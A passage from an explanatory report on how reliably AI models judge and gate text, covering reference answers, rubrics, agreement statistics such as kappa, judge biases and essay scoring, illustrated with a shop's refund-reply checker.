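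A long, freely worded text can still have one correct result. The finance answers in Krumdick and colleagues' study ran to several steps of reasoning, but each had to reach the right figure, and reference answers helped the checker. The wording of the refund reply is also open, but the refund period is 30 days and this customer either qualifies or does not. The shop could tell the checker "this order qualifies until 14 March" instead of showing it a model reply, so that it doesn't reject replies merely for differing from the example. An essay has no such result to supply, except for individual facts.

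### References that are wrong or incomplete

A reference is only useful if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. In a separate test, they gave judges references with a deliberate error, and the judges' agreement with experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. Agreement was 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had verified, almost as high as the 0.69 with references written by experts. An expert may therefore only need to check a reference, which takes less time than writing one.

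Incomplete references can lead a checker to reject good answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge using references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out something acceptable. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

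Judges also do not always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given, so an answer that matched the false reference should have passed. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges were grading by their own answers instead of the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken answer. It was also small for facts that change quickly, about which models are presumably less confident.

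Asking GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on those science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, lost no more than 3 points on any of the four datasets.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite behaviour. Its judges used a short reference text to check the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. On two benchmarks, changing the reference to name a wrong value lowered the judges' acceptance of the correct value by 15 to 57 percentage points. Both findings may be right. Training gives a model strong expectations about school science but none about which order number an agent should have typed, so the model has more basis for overruling the reference in the first case.

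Like an order number, a shop's policy is usually something the checker has to be shown. But some policies go against common practice, and the checker might treat them as mistakes. The shop can test for this by giving the checker an invented policy with an odd return period, such as 17 days, and seeing whether its verdicts follow that policy.

### Stating the requirements

The checker needs the source as evidence, but it also needs to be told what counts as a fault. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of inputs on 166 answers to separate the two effects. Showing the language model the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements the answer had to meet removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer, more than any other input, but did not help the checker find more errors.

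The requirements should be specific to the task. A general list of 25 kinds of fault worked less well when the researchers tried it on instruction-following. The checker found 8 percentage points more violations but raised 19 points more false alarms. A long list may lead a model to find some of each kind of fault.

The researchers also numbered the source's sentences and made the checker cite one for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point. Citations are also easy to check, since a program can confirm that the cited sentence exists and a person can read it in seconds. Avoiding false complaints matters more when the writer revises its text in response, because they can lead it to break correct sentences.

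Asking for an overall mark gives the checker much less guidance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses without a reference. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, where a pass mark can hardly separate good responses from bad ones.

The exact wording of the instructions seems to matter less for strong models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, compares three wordings of the same instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average score varied by less than one point out of 100. But for a single judge in a single language, the best and worst wordings differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, so a team that checks replies in only one language should test the wording in that language.

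### Checking a long text claim by claim

A checker that reads a long essay in one go can overlook a false sentence in the middle. In the usual alternative, a model splits the text into separate claims, a search finds the source sentences closest to each claim, the checker decides whether those sentences support it, and a program combines the verdicts. Each decision is then small, and a rejection identifies the claim that caused it.

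The drawback is that false alarms add up. Suppose the gate accepts a text only when every claim passes, and the checker accepts each correct claim with probability *b*. If its errors are independent, a text with *n* claims, all correct, passes with probability *b*ⁿ. When given the source, Gemini accepted 85% of supported claims in Kumar and colleagues' test. At that rate, a text with ten claims, all correct, would pass only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). To pass 90% of such texts, the checker could wrongly reject only about 1% of correct claims. For texts with 30 claims, the limit is about 0.35%.

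A system can soften this by checking a failed claim again. For example, it could send the claim back to the checker with more of the source, or ask a stronger model about that claim alone. The second check takes little compute because it covers one sentence, but it also gives a false claim another chance to pass.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions, because it only examines what the text says. An installation guide may contain only true statements and still skip the step that backs up the user's data. To catch this, the checker also has to start from a list of requirements and look for each one in the text. An essay needs at least one reading from start to finish as well, to check whether the argument holds together.

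### One rubric or several questions

A team with several criteria can put them all in one prompt or ask about each one separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a second study from RAND, compared these approaches on four tasks that experts had graded. The graders were five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that are now old. The simplest method put the experts' rubric, the task and the response into a single prompt. The alternatives split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria for essays and harmful responses, and asked about one required item at a time for the two biology tasks.

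The table shows the range of average errors across the five models. An error of 0.12 means the model's scores were off by an average of 12% of the scale, or between half a point and one point out of six for the essays.

| Task | One rubric in one prompt | Separate criteria or items |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.119–0.136 | 0.136–0.180 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098–0.146 | 0.196–0.387 |
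| Long biology answers | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 |

The single rubric did as well as separate questions, or better, in most cases. The exception was the biology answers, which had to contain up to 22 specific items. For these, separate questions helped the three smaller models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The two larger models did slightly better with everything in one prompt. These differences are uncertain because there were only 48 answers, but Subramanian found a similar pattern. Checklists of yes-or-no questions raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 percentage points on a test of instruction-following. Only one of the five strongest models gained significantly, by about 7 points on a single benchmark.

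Better models produced the study's headline result, a reduction in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric, so that result is little help in deciding how to write a rubric. The study compared five models with weaker graders (an older fine-tuned model on one task and GPT-4.1 nano on another) that also used the single rubric. The evidence about the method is in the table, which compares different ways of grading with the same models.

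More elaborate instructions often made the checker less accurate. When a model rewrote the rubric in greater detail, errors on the harmful-response task rose to between 0.44 and 0.52. Software that automatically tuned the prompt on artificial examples raised GPT-4o's error on essays from 0.119 to 0.333, probably because the examples did not resemble real essays. In a small comparison, GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric graded essays slightly more accurately than three administrative assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

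Dev and colleagues measured how far scores were from the experts' scores, rather than α or β. A grader can be close to the experts on average and still pass the few outputs that most need to be blocked. A gate therefore needs a rubric that lists which failures are enough to block an output.

### A rubric for the refund reply

The shop could give its checker these five lines and tell it to answer yes or no to each, and to accept the reply only if every answer is yes.

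| Line of the rubric | An error it catches | What the checker must see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every statement about the customer's rights agrees with the policy. Quote the policy sentence for each. | "within 60 days", "you have two months" | The policy |
| 2. The reply applies the policy correctly to this order. | "You have 30 days, so you can still return them", sent on day 41 | The order record and today's date |
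| 3. The reply mentions every condition the customer still has to meet. | No mention that the headphones must come back in their box | The policy and the order record |
| 4. The reply promises only actions that the system can carry out. | "I'll email you a prepaid label today" from a system that cannot send labels | A list of the system's actions |
| 5. The reply answers the customer's question and says what to do next. | A correct summary of the policy that never says yes or no | The customer's message |

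A checker can assess only line 5 without material from the shop. If it is shown just the request and response, as is usual, it will have to guess at the other four.

The rule that a reply must pass every line is as important as the lines themselves. If the customer bought the headphones last week, the policy has no further conditions and the system can send labels, the 60-day reply fails only line 1. It would score four out of five, and a pass mark of 80% would release it. Tone is left off the list on purpose, because a slightly stiff reply is rarely worth blocking and a friendly one should not earn points that make up for a false promise. The shop may still want to measure tone.

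All five lines can go in one prompt for a strong model. Five separate questions may work better for a small, cheap one, which is worth testing. The rubric cannot catch a mistake in the policy file itself, because the writer and the checker would both read the same wrong number.

Before relying on the rubric, the shop can test it on a few replies whose verdicts are obvious. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, tests its essay graders this way. Along with the real essays, the graders receive the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The shop could similarly use a reply that a support manager has approved, a good reply to another customer, and one that only restates the question. It should also include the 60-day reply and a correct reply in unusual wording.

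## How closely do AI checkers agree with human readers?

A few test replies with obvious verdicts can expose a broken checker, but most real replies are less clear-cut. For those, researchers compare the checker's verdicts with people's, and the results depend heavily on the measure of agreement and the readers they choose. The same checker can score 85% on one measure and 0.51 out of 1 on another. It can also agree fairly well with one group of readers and hardly at all with another group that read the same texts.

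### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who never read the texts would still agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

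The checker judged 860 of the shop's 1,000 replies correctly, so *p*ₒ = 0.86. Of the 1,000 replies, 80% met the shop's standard, and the checker accepted 78%. Two raters accepting at random at those rates would both accept 62.4% of the replies (0.80 × 0.78) and both reject 4.4% (0.20 × 0.22), so *p*ₑ = 0.668. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.58. The lenient and strict checkers, which were also 86% accurate, have kappas of 0.45 and 0.65. A program that accepted everything would be 80% accurate and have a kappa of 0.

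*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If two raters each use the same one of two labels 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the batch as well as the checker. If 95% of the shop's replies were acceptable instead of 80%, the same checker would have a kappa of 0.34, even with β and α unchanged. Nobody can work out β or α from kappa alone, so a gate still needs both rates.

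### What 21 judges scored

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which people had picked the answer they preferred or called a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for five of the judges.

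| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |

The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4, released almost two years after GPT-4o, scored no higher than GPT-4o on MT-Bench but about twice as high on JudgeBench.

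JudgeBench tests whether a judge can work out which answer is right, and stronger models can do that more often. MT-Bench instead uses people's preferences as labels. Because people often disagree, even a perfect judge of quality could not match all of those labels.

Newer models have replaced most of these judges. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in models that have it built in, so current judges that reason before judging may do better, particularly on JudgeBench.

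### Why 85% became 0.51

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 84.9% of items, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa for every judge, and attributed it to chance agreement. Their advice to report kappa is sound, but chance accounts for only about half of the gap.

The 84.9% excludes every item that people called a tie. The remaining items have only two possible human labels, so chance agreement is about one half, and kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.70. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would raise kappa to 0.77. Neither figure is near 0.511, so they almost certainly calculated kappa on all the items, including ties.

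Working backwards from their kappa, with chance at one third, gives the agreement on the full set:

*p*ₒ = 0.511 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 0.67

Counting ties lowers agreement from 85% to about 67%, and correcting for chance lowers it from 0.67 to 0.51. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar drop for GPT-4 when they counted ties.

The first step reflects real disagreement, because people saw no difference between two answers but the AI judge preferred one. This disagreement is harmless for someone choosing between two drafts, since either would do.

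### A judge can repeat itself and still be wrong

Many teams check an AI judge by running it again to see whether its verdicts change. Norman and colleagues did this three to five times per item. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, and its individual verdicts on MT-Bench matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its choice on 19% of pairs in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.289 on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable and also favoured answers in one position.

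Repeatability depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues set it to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier left the randomness on, and Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench items. They also tested three judges with the randomness off on a different task, spotting summaries that contradict their articles. Balanced accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each judge, so the extra stability did not improve the verdicts.

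Tiwari (2026) shows in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* that AI judges can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Two small models that run on a local computer scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the people's average scores, and Qwen's had 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Llama scored answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen 10 points too high. Both judges are weak by current standards, and a tiny GPT-2 model wrote all the answers, so the exact figures won't apply to modern systems.

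More elaborate statistics can mislead in the same way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. Zhu then calculated KR-20, which exam designers use to check whether the items on a test rank people consistently. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a judge that never erred would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

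Zhu's comparison with the correct verdicts showed that the judge marked 10.4% of the points missing from an answer as present, and 0.1% of the points that were present as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

An AI judge that gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt may still change it when the prompt changes slightly. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to judges' prompts. They measured how much the meaning of each score shifted between versions and treated anything below 0.1 as acceptable. For news summaries, GPT-4o mini scored 0.04 when rating relevance but 0.92 when rating factual consistency, so a judge that is stable on one criterion may not be stable on another. Choi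 and colleagues compare a judge with people only after it has passed this stage, which makes sense because passing doesn't show that its scores are right.

### Position bias

A bias pushes verdicts in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many verdicts as random errors tend to. The best-known bias in pairwise checking is a preference for the answer in a particular position, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this preference comes from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but they did not test either explanation.

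"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) used pairs of very similar answers to measure how often the order of the answers affects an AI judge's verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, where the answers differ more, swapping the order changed between 3.5% and 19% of verdicts, depending on the judge. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the range was 2% to 38%, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changing about 2% of their verdicts.

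A checker's average preference can hide the effect of answer order on its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 chose the first answer almost exactly as often as chance would predict, yet it changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the two answers were swapped, presumably because it favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

Older open models can be much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four model families of 2024. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the results overall and 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its results, so these judges must have been choosing based on position.

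The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This doubles the number of comparisons and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real preference the judge had on the pairs recorded as ties. A gate that checks one reply at a time avoids the bias because it doesn't compare answers. The bias still matters if the shop's system writes several drafts and a judge chooses one to send.

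### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more of what the reader asked for, so an AI judge that has learned to associate length with quality may also reward padding. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking 23 answers that contained a list and repeating each list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

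Norman and colleagues report almost no correlation (less than 0.011) between the verdicts of the 21 judges from 2026 and the difference in length between answers. They warn that they used only one set of instructions. The correlation also does not control for quality, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers happened to be worse. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), however, reports a length bias in three of its four judges.

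Formatting can also affect a model's verdict, because an extra blank line or indentation that a reader hardly notices changes the model's input. Dev and colleagues at RAND used their testing tool to alter the layout, wording or length of responses without changing the content, then checked how often four judges still gave the expected verdict. The table shows the averages, rounded to whole percentages. FORTRESS and HarmBench both contain responses to harmful requests.

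| Texts | Unchanged | New layout | Reworded | Lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | 38% | 35–53% | 60% | 43% |
| HarmBench, yes or no | 68% | 50–62% | 72% | 77% |
| FORTRESS, yes or no | 83% | 73–83% | 58% | 65% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges' verdicts more than rewording does, which holds for the essays and HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. The column for unchanged texts shows that the judges gave the expected verdict on the original essays only 38% of the time, so the low figures for essays with new layouts or added length are not evidence of bias. The HarmBench figures do suggest an effect of layout, and the FORTRESS figures suggest an effect of length. But each benchmark had only about ten original responses, so none of these differences is certain.

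A support team can easily run the same test on its own checker by using a program to add blank lines or indentation to replies that already have verdicts. The team should also resubmit some replies unchanged to see how many verdicts change anyway.

### Preference for one's own text

Companies often use the same model to write and to check, and the model may rate its own work too highly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether models are biased towards their own work.

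An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Even when a judge picks its own wrong answer, it may do so because it can't solve the problem. It then has little basis for choosing between two answers and will often pick the wrong one, whoever wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for a judge's uncertainty on questions it had answered badly. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how often the judge chose each. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Across repeats of four earlier studies, this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the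 results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, though, and on general requests Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points.

Results for newer judges are similarly mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores that ten judges gave to their own and to other models' texts. Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

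*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge favored its own answers, but the size of the preference depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge gives all answers low scores, so comparing its raw scores with those of other judges can hide a preference that appears in its rankings.

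A judge may also favour models related to it. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, without any judge seeing its own text. Each judge's support for its own family over the others mostly reflected which family wrote the best answers, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Answers from Yi won 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and this advantage remained after the researchers accounted for human preferences.

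Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model can calculate how probable each word of a text is, and the judges assigned about twice the probability to words in their own family's answers as to words in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. The models are old, and the effect is smaller than the position bias in the same study. Even so, a shop that lets one model both write and check takes a separate risk, because related models can make the same mistakes.

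### Which people?

News summaries provide the clearest evidence that agreement depends on who the human readers are. In the SummEval benchmark, 16 systems each summarized the same 100 articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, score summaries that experts and crowdworkers had also rated. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. The same judge would therefore seem fairly good or useless depending on which group's ratings it was compared with.

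One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

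The two groups seem to have rated different things. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary was about but hardly at all on which system had written it, whereas the experts' ratings differed clearly between systems. Narayanan ruled out summary length as the cause but could not identify the real one. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores before the second. The result comes from only one dataset, so experts and crowdworkers may not always differ this much.

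The shop faces a similar choice. Customers could rate its replies for helpfulness, but they don't know the policy and would probably like the 60-day promise, which a support manager would reject. A checker that agreed closely with the customers would therefore be bad at stopping wrong replies.

### How well people agree with one another

An AI judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well the people agree with each other. The table compares both kinds of agreement within the same studies. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure related to kappa that allows more than two raters.

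| Texts | Measure | Between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench answers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.24–0.43 |
| Summaries, experts | Correlation | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, crowdworkers | Correlation | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2's answers | Correlation | 0.97 | 0.28–0.34 |

The first row comes from Haldar and Hockenmaier, the next two from Narayanan and the last from Tiwari. In all four rows, people agreed with one another more than the AI judges agreed with them. Most of those judges were small or old models, and the best 2026 judges have caught up with people on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 63% of the time there when ties were included. If chance agreement is one third, that is a kappa of about 0.45, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.511. A judge can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other if its verdicts are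 close to the majority's.

Agreement between people can also change. On the summaries, the experts' agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Discussing or comparing scores may clarify a standard, but it may also lead raters to copy one another. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 judgments that differed from their own, the people called them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some disagreements therefore come from a reader missing something, although people can also give up a correct choice because an explanation sounds confident.

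### When there is no right answer

Some critics argue that comparing AI checkers with people makes no sense for subjective qualities. If no essay is truly more persuasive than another, an AI checker that disagrees with readers has made no error, and a high kappa shows only that its ratings match their taste.

Such a kappa does not measure correctness, as the objection says, but a pass/fail check on tone or persuasiveness can still have a definite standard, which is the verdict a particular group of readers would give. For example, a publisher can measure how well a checker predicts whether its own editors would accept an essay, though the result would hold only for those editors. If two of them agree with each other at a kappa of 0.5, the publisher can't expect the checker to agree at 0.9 with both. The publisher could write a clearer rubric, or accept that whether some essays pass will depend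 on who reads them.

Most texts also mix matters of taste and fact, and a single rating combines the two. The shop can keep them apart by asking readers to rate tone separately and collecting a label for each line of its rubric.

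## How well do checkers judge essays, technical documents and support replies?

Most tests of AI judges use short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that answers average 194 tokens, or roughly 150 words, in MT-Bench and 446 tokens in JudgeBench, two well-known tests. Essays and reports also have qualities that barely arise in short answers, such as the order of their parts, the depth of their coverage and consistency between pages. A judge that does well on one kind of long text can perform close to chance on another.

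### Long reports

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, a test with 1,944 items in English and Chinese. The texts average about 9,250 tokens and include research reports, surveys of scientific papers, creative writing, reviews of clinical studies and long solutions to problems with one right answer. Experts supplied the correct judgements. For most of the texts, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the same text as the experts. For the solutions, it is the share that the judge correctly labelled right or wrong.

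The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-Max, which reached the highest average in the study (67%) when it had reference material. Depending on the task, this material was a correct answer, an expert's report or relevant evidence.

| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Research reports with tables and layout | 43% | 50% | 48% | 47% |
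| Scientific surveys, structure | 71% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 72% | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Creative writing | 59% | 59% | – | – |
| Solutions with one right answer | 53% | 54% | 83% | 81% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |

Reference material helped most with the solutions, because the judge could compare the final answer with the correct one instead of solving the problem. The rubric raised the accuracy of every judge in the study on the plain-text research reports. Neither helped Qwen3-Max with the clinical reviews, where judging insight takes medical knowledge that a list of criteria does not provide.

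Giving the judges extra material could also make them less accurate. On the content of scientific surveys, the rubric lowered their average accuracy from 58% to 49%, perhaps because its criteria differed from what the experts had in mind. On the structure of the surveys, GPT-5.2 scored 72% with the rubric but 15% with the rubric and references together. Part of that drop may come from how Chen and colleagues scored the judges. They counted a judgement as wrong if the prompt was too long for the model or the model refused to answer, and the surveys average almost 29,000 tokens each.

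Accuracies near 50% are hard to interpret, because guessing does not always score 50%. Experts and judges can both rate two texts as equal, and a verdict counts as right only if it matches exactly, ties included. If the experts call a tie on a share *h* of the pairs, and a guessing judge does so on a share *t*, the judge will be right on this share:

*ht* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*) / 2

A judge that guessed at random would agree with the experts on 50% of pairs if there were no ties, but on only 34.5% if the experts tied on 10% of pairs and the judge on 30%. The 43% agreement for research reports with layout may therefore be better than guessing. Chen and colleagues compare the overall average of 56% with a baseline of 50%. That baseline is probably too high for the tasks where judges score each text separately.

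Some results are worse than guessing. On the clinical reviews, GPT-5.2 had to pick one of two texts and agreed with the experts only 41% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In 56% of the pairs, it picked the same position after the texts were swapped, so it was right in one order and wrong in the other. It must therefore have agreed with the experts on only about 30% of the remaining pairs. The set is small, but this suggests that GPT-5.2 judged insight by different criteria from the experts.

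Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length. The checkers' accuracy generally fell as texts got longer for the research reports with layout, the surveys and the solutions, but not for the other three datasets.

One of the errors shows how a long text can mislead a judge. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly software commands and general background, and covered orientation in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A rubric could target this error by stating the user's central question and having the judge find where the report answers it.

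### Single errors in a long text

Measuring how often a judge agrees with experts does not show which faults it notices. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested which faults judges notice by planting errors in the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information, read it and write a report. They started with good work and had an AI model insert one error into a single step or passage, leaving the rest unchanged. Two people then confirmed that the error was present and that the original did not contain it. This produced 140 pairs of original and altered work where the error was in the agent's reasoning, 132 where it was in the agent's use of tools, and 200 where it was in the final report.

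In the main test, each judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. The best judge of reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best judge of tool use (54.5%) and final reports (47.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 35% of the final reports.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 50% that guessing would score in a two-way choice, because equal scores count as failures. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning errors, almost certainly because it kept giving both versions the same score. Equal scores still matter when a judge is used as a gate, because no pass mark can release the original report and block a damaged one that scores at least as high. The best judge in this test scored the damaged version at least as high as the original for over half of the errors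 in final reports.

Scoring passages instead of whole reports raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57% when they used a rubric. Without one, Gemini succeeded on only 23% of the passages. Scoring the whole text worked better for faults that don't show in any single passage, such as drifting off the topic. In everyday use, the checker would have to judge every passage, so false alarms would add up as they do in claim-by-claim checking.

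### School and university essays

Studies of essay marking usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa for scores on a scale. It treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − Σ*wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ* / Σ*wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*, where *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*K* − 1)²

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the number of essays that a person scored *i* and the model scored *j*, *Eᵢⱼ* is the number expected by chance, and *K* is the number of points on the scale. A two-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

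Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open models score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection in which people had scored each essay from 1 to 6. The models' agreement with the human scores, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, below the 0.70 that automated scoring normally has to reach before schools or exam bodies use it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, about the same as the agreement between human raters on this collection, but it scored only 50 essays, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

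Agreement between human raters also varies between sets of essays, so a model that matches it on one set may fall far short of it on another. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), two trained raters scored stories by students in grades 6 to 8 and reached a QWK of 0.94 to 0.96.

The open models in Rangel and Davalos's study bunched their scores in the middle. About 97% of their scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. The choice of pass mark therefore matters. Of the 72 essays with a human score of 5 or 6, the typical model gave only about 3% a similarly high score, so as a gate with a pass mark of 5 it would have a β of about 0.03.

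Such a model may still put essays in roughly the right order, so a few essays with human scores can show where the pass mark should be. Rangel and Davalos used 100 of them to convert the models' scores to the human scale. They also included the length of the essay, because human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, while the typical model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42. In one run, the formula was:

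*s* = −6.91 + 0.57*m* + 1.39 ln(*words*)

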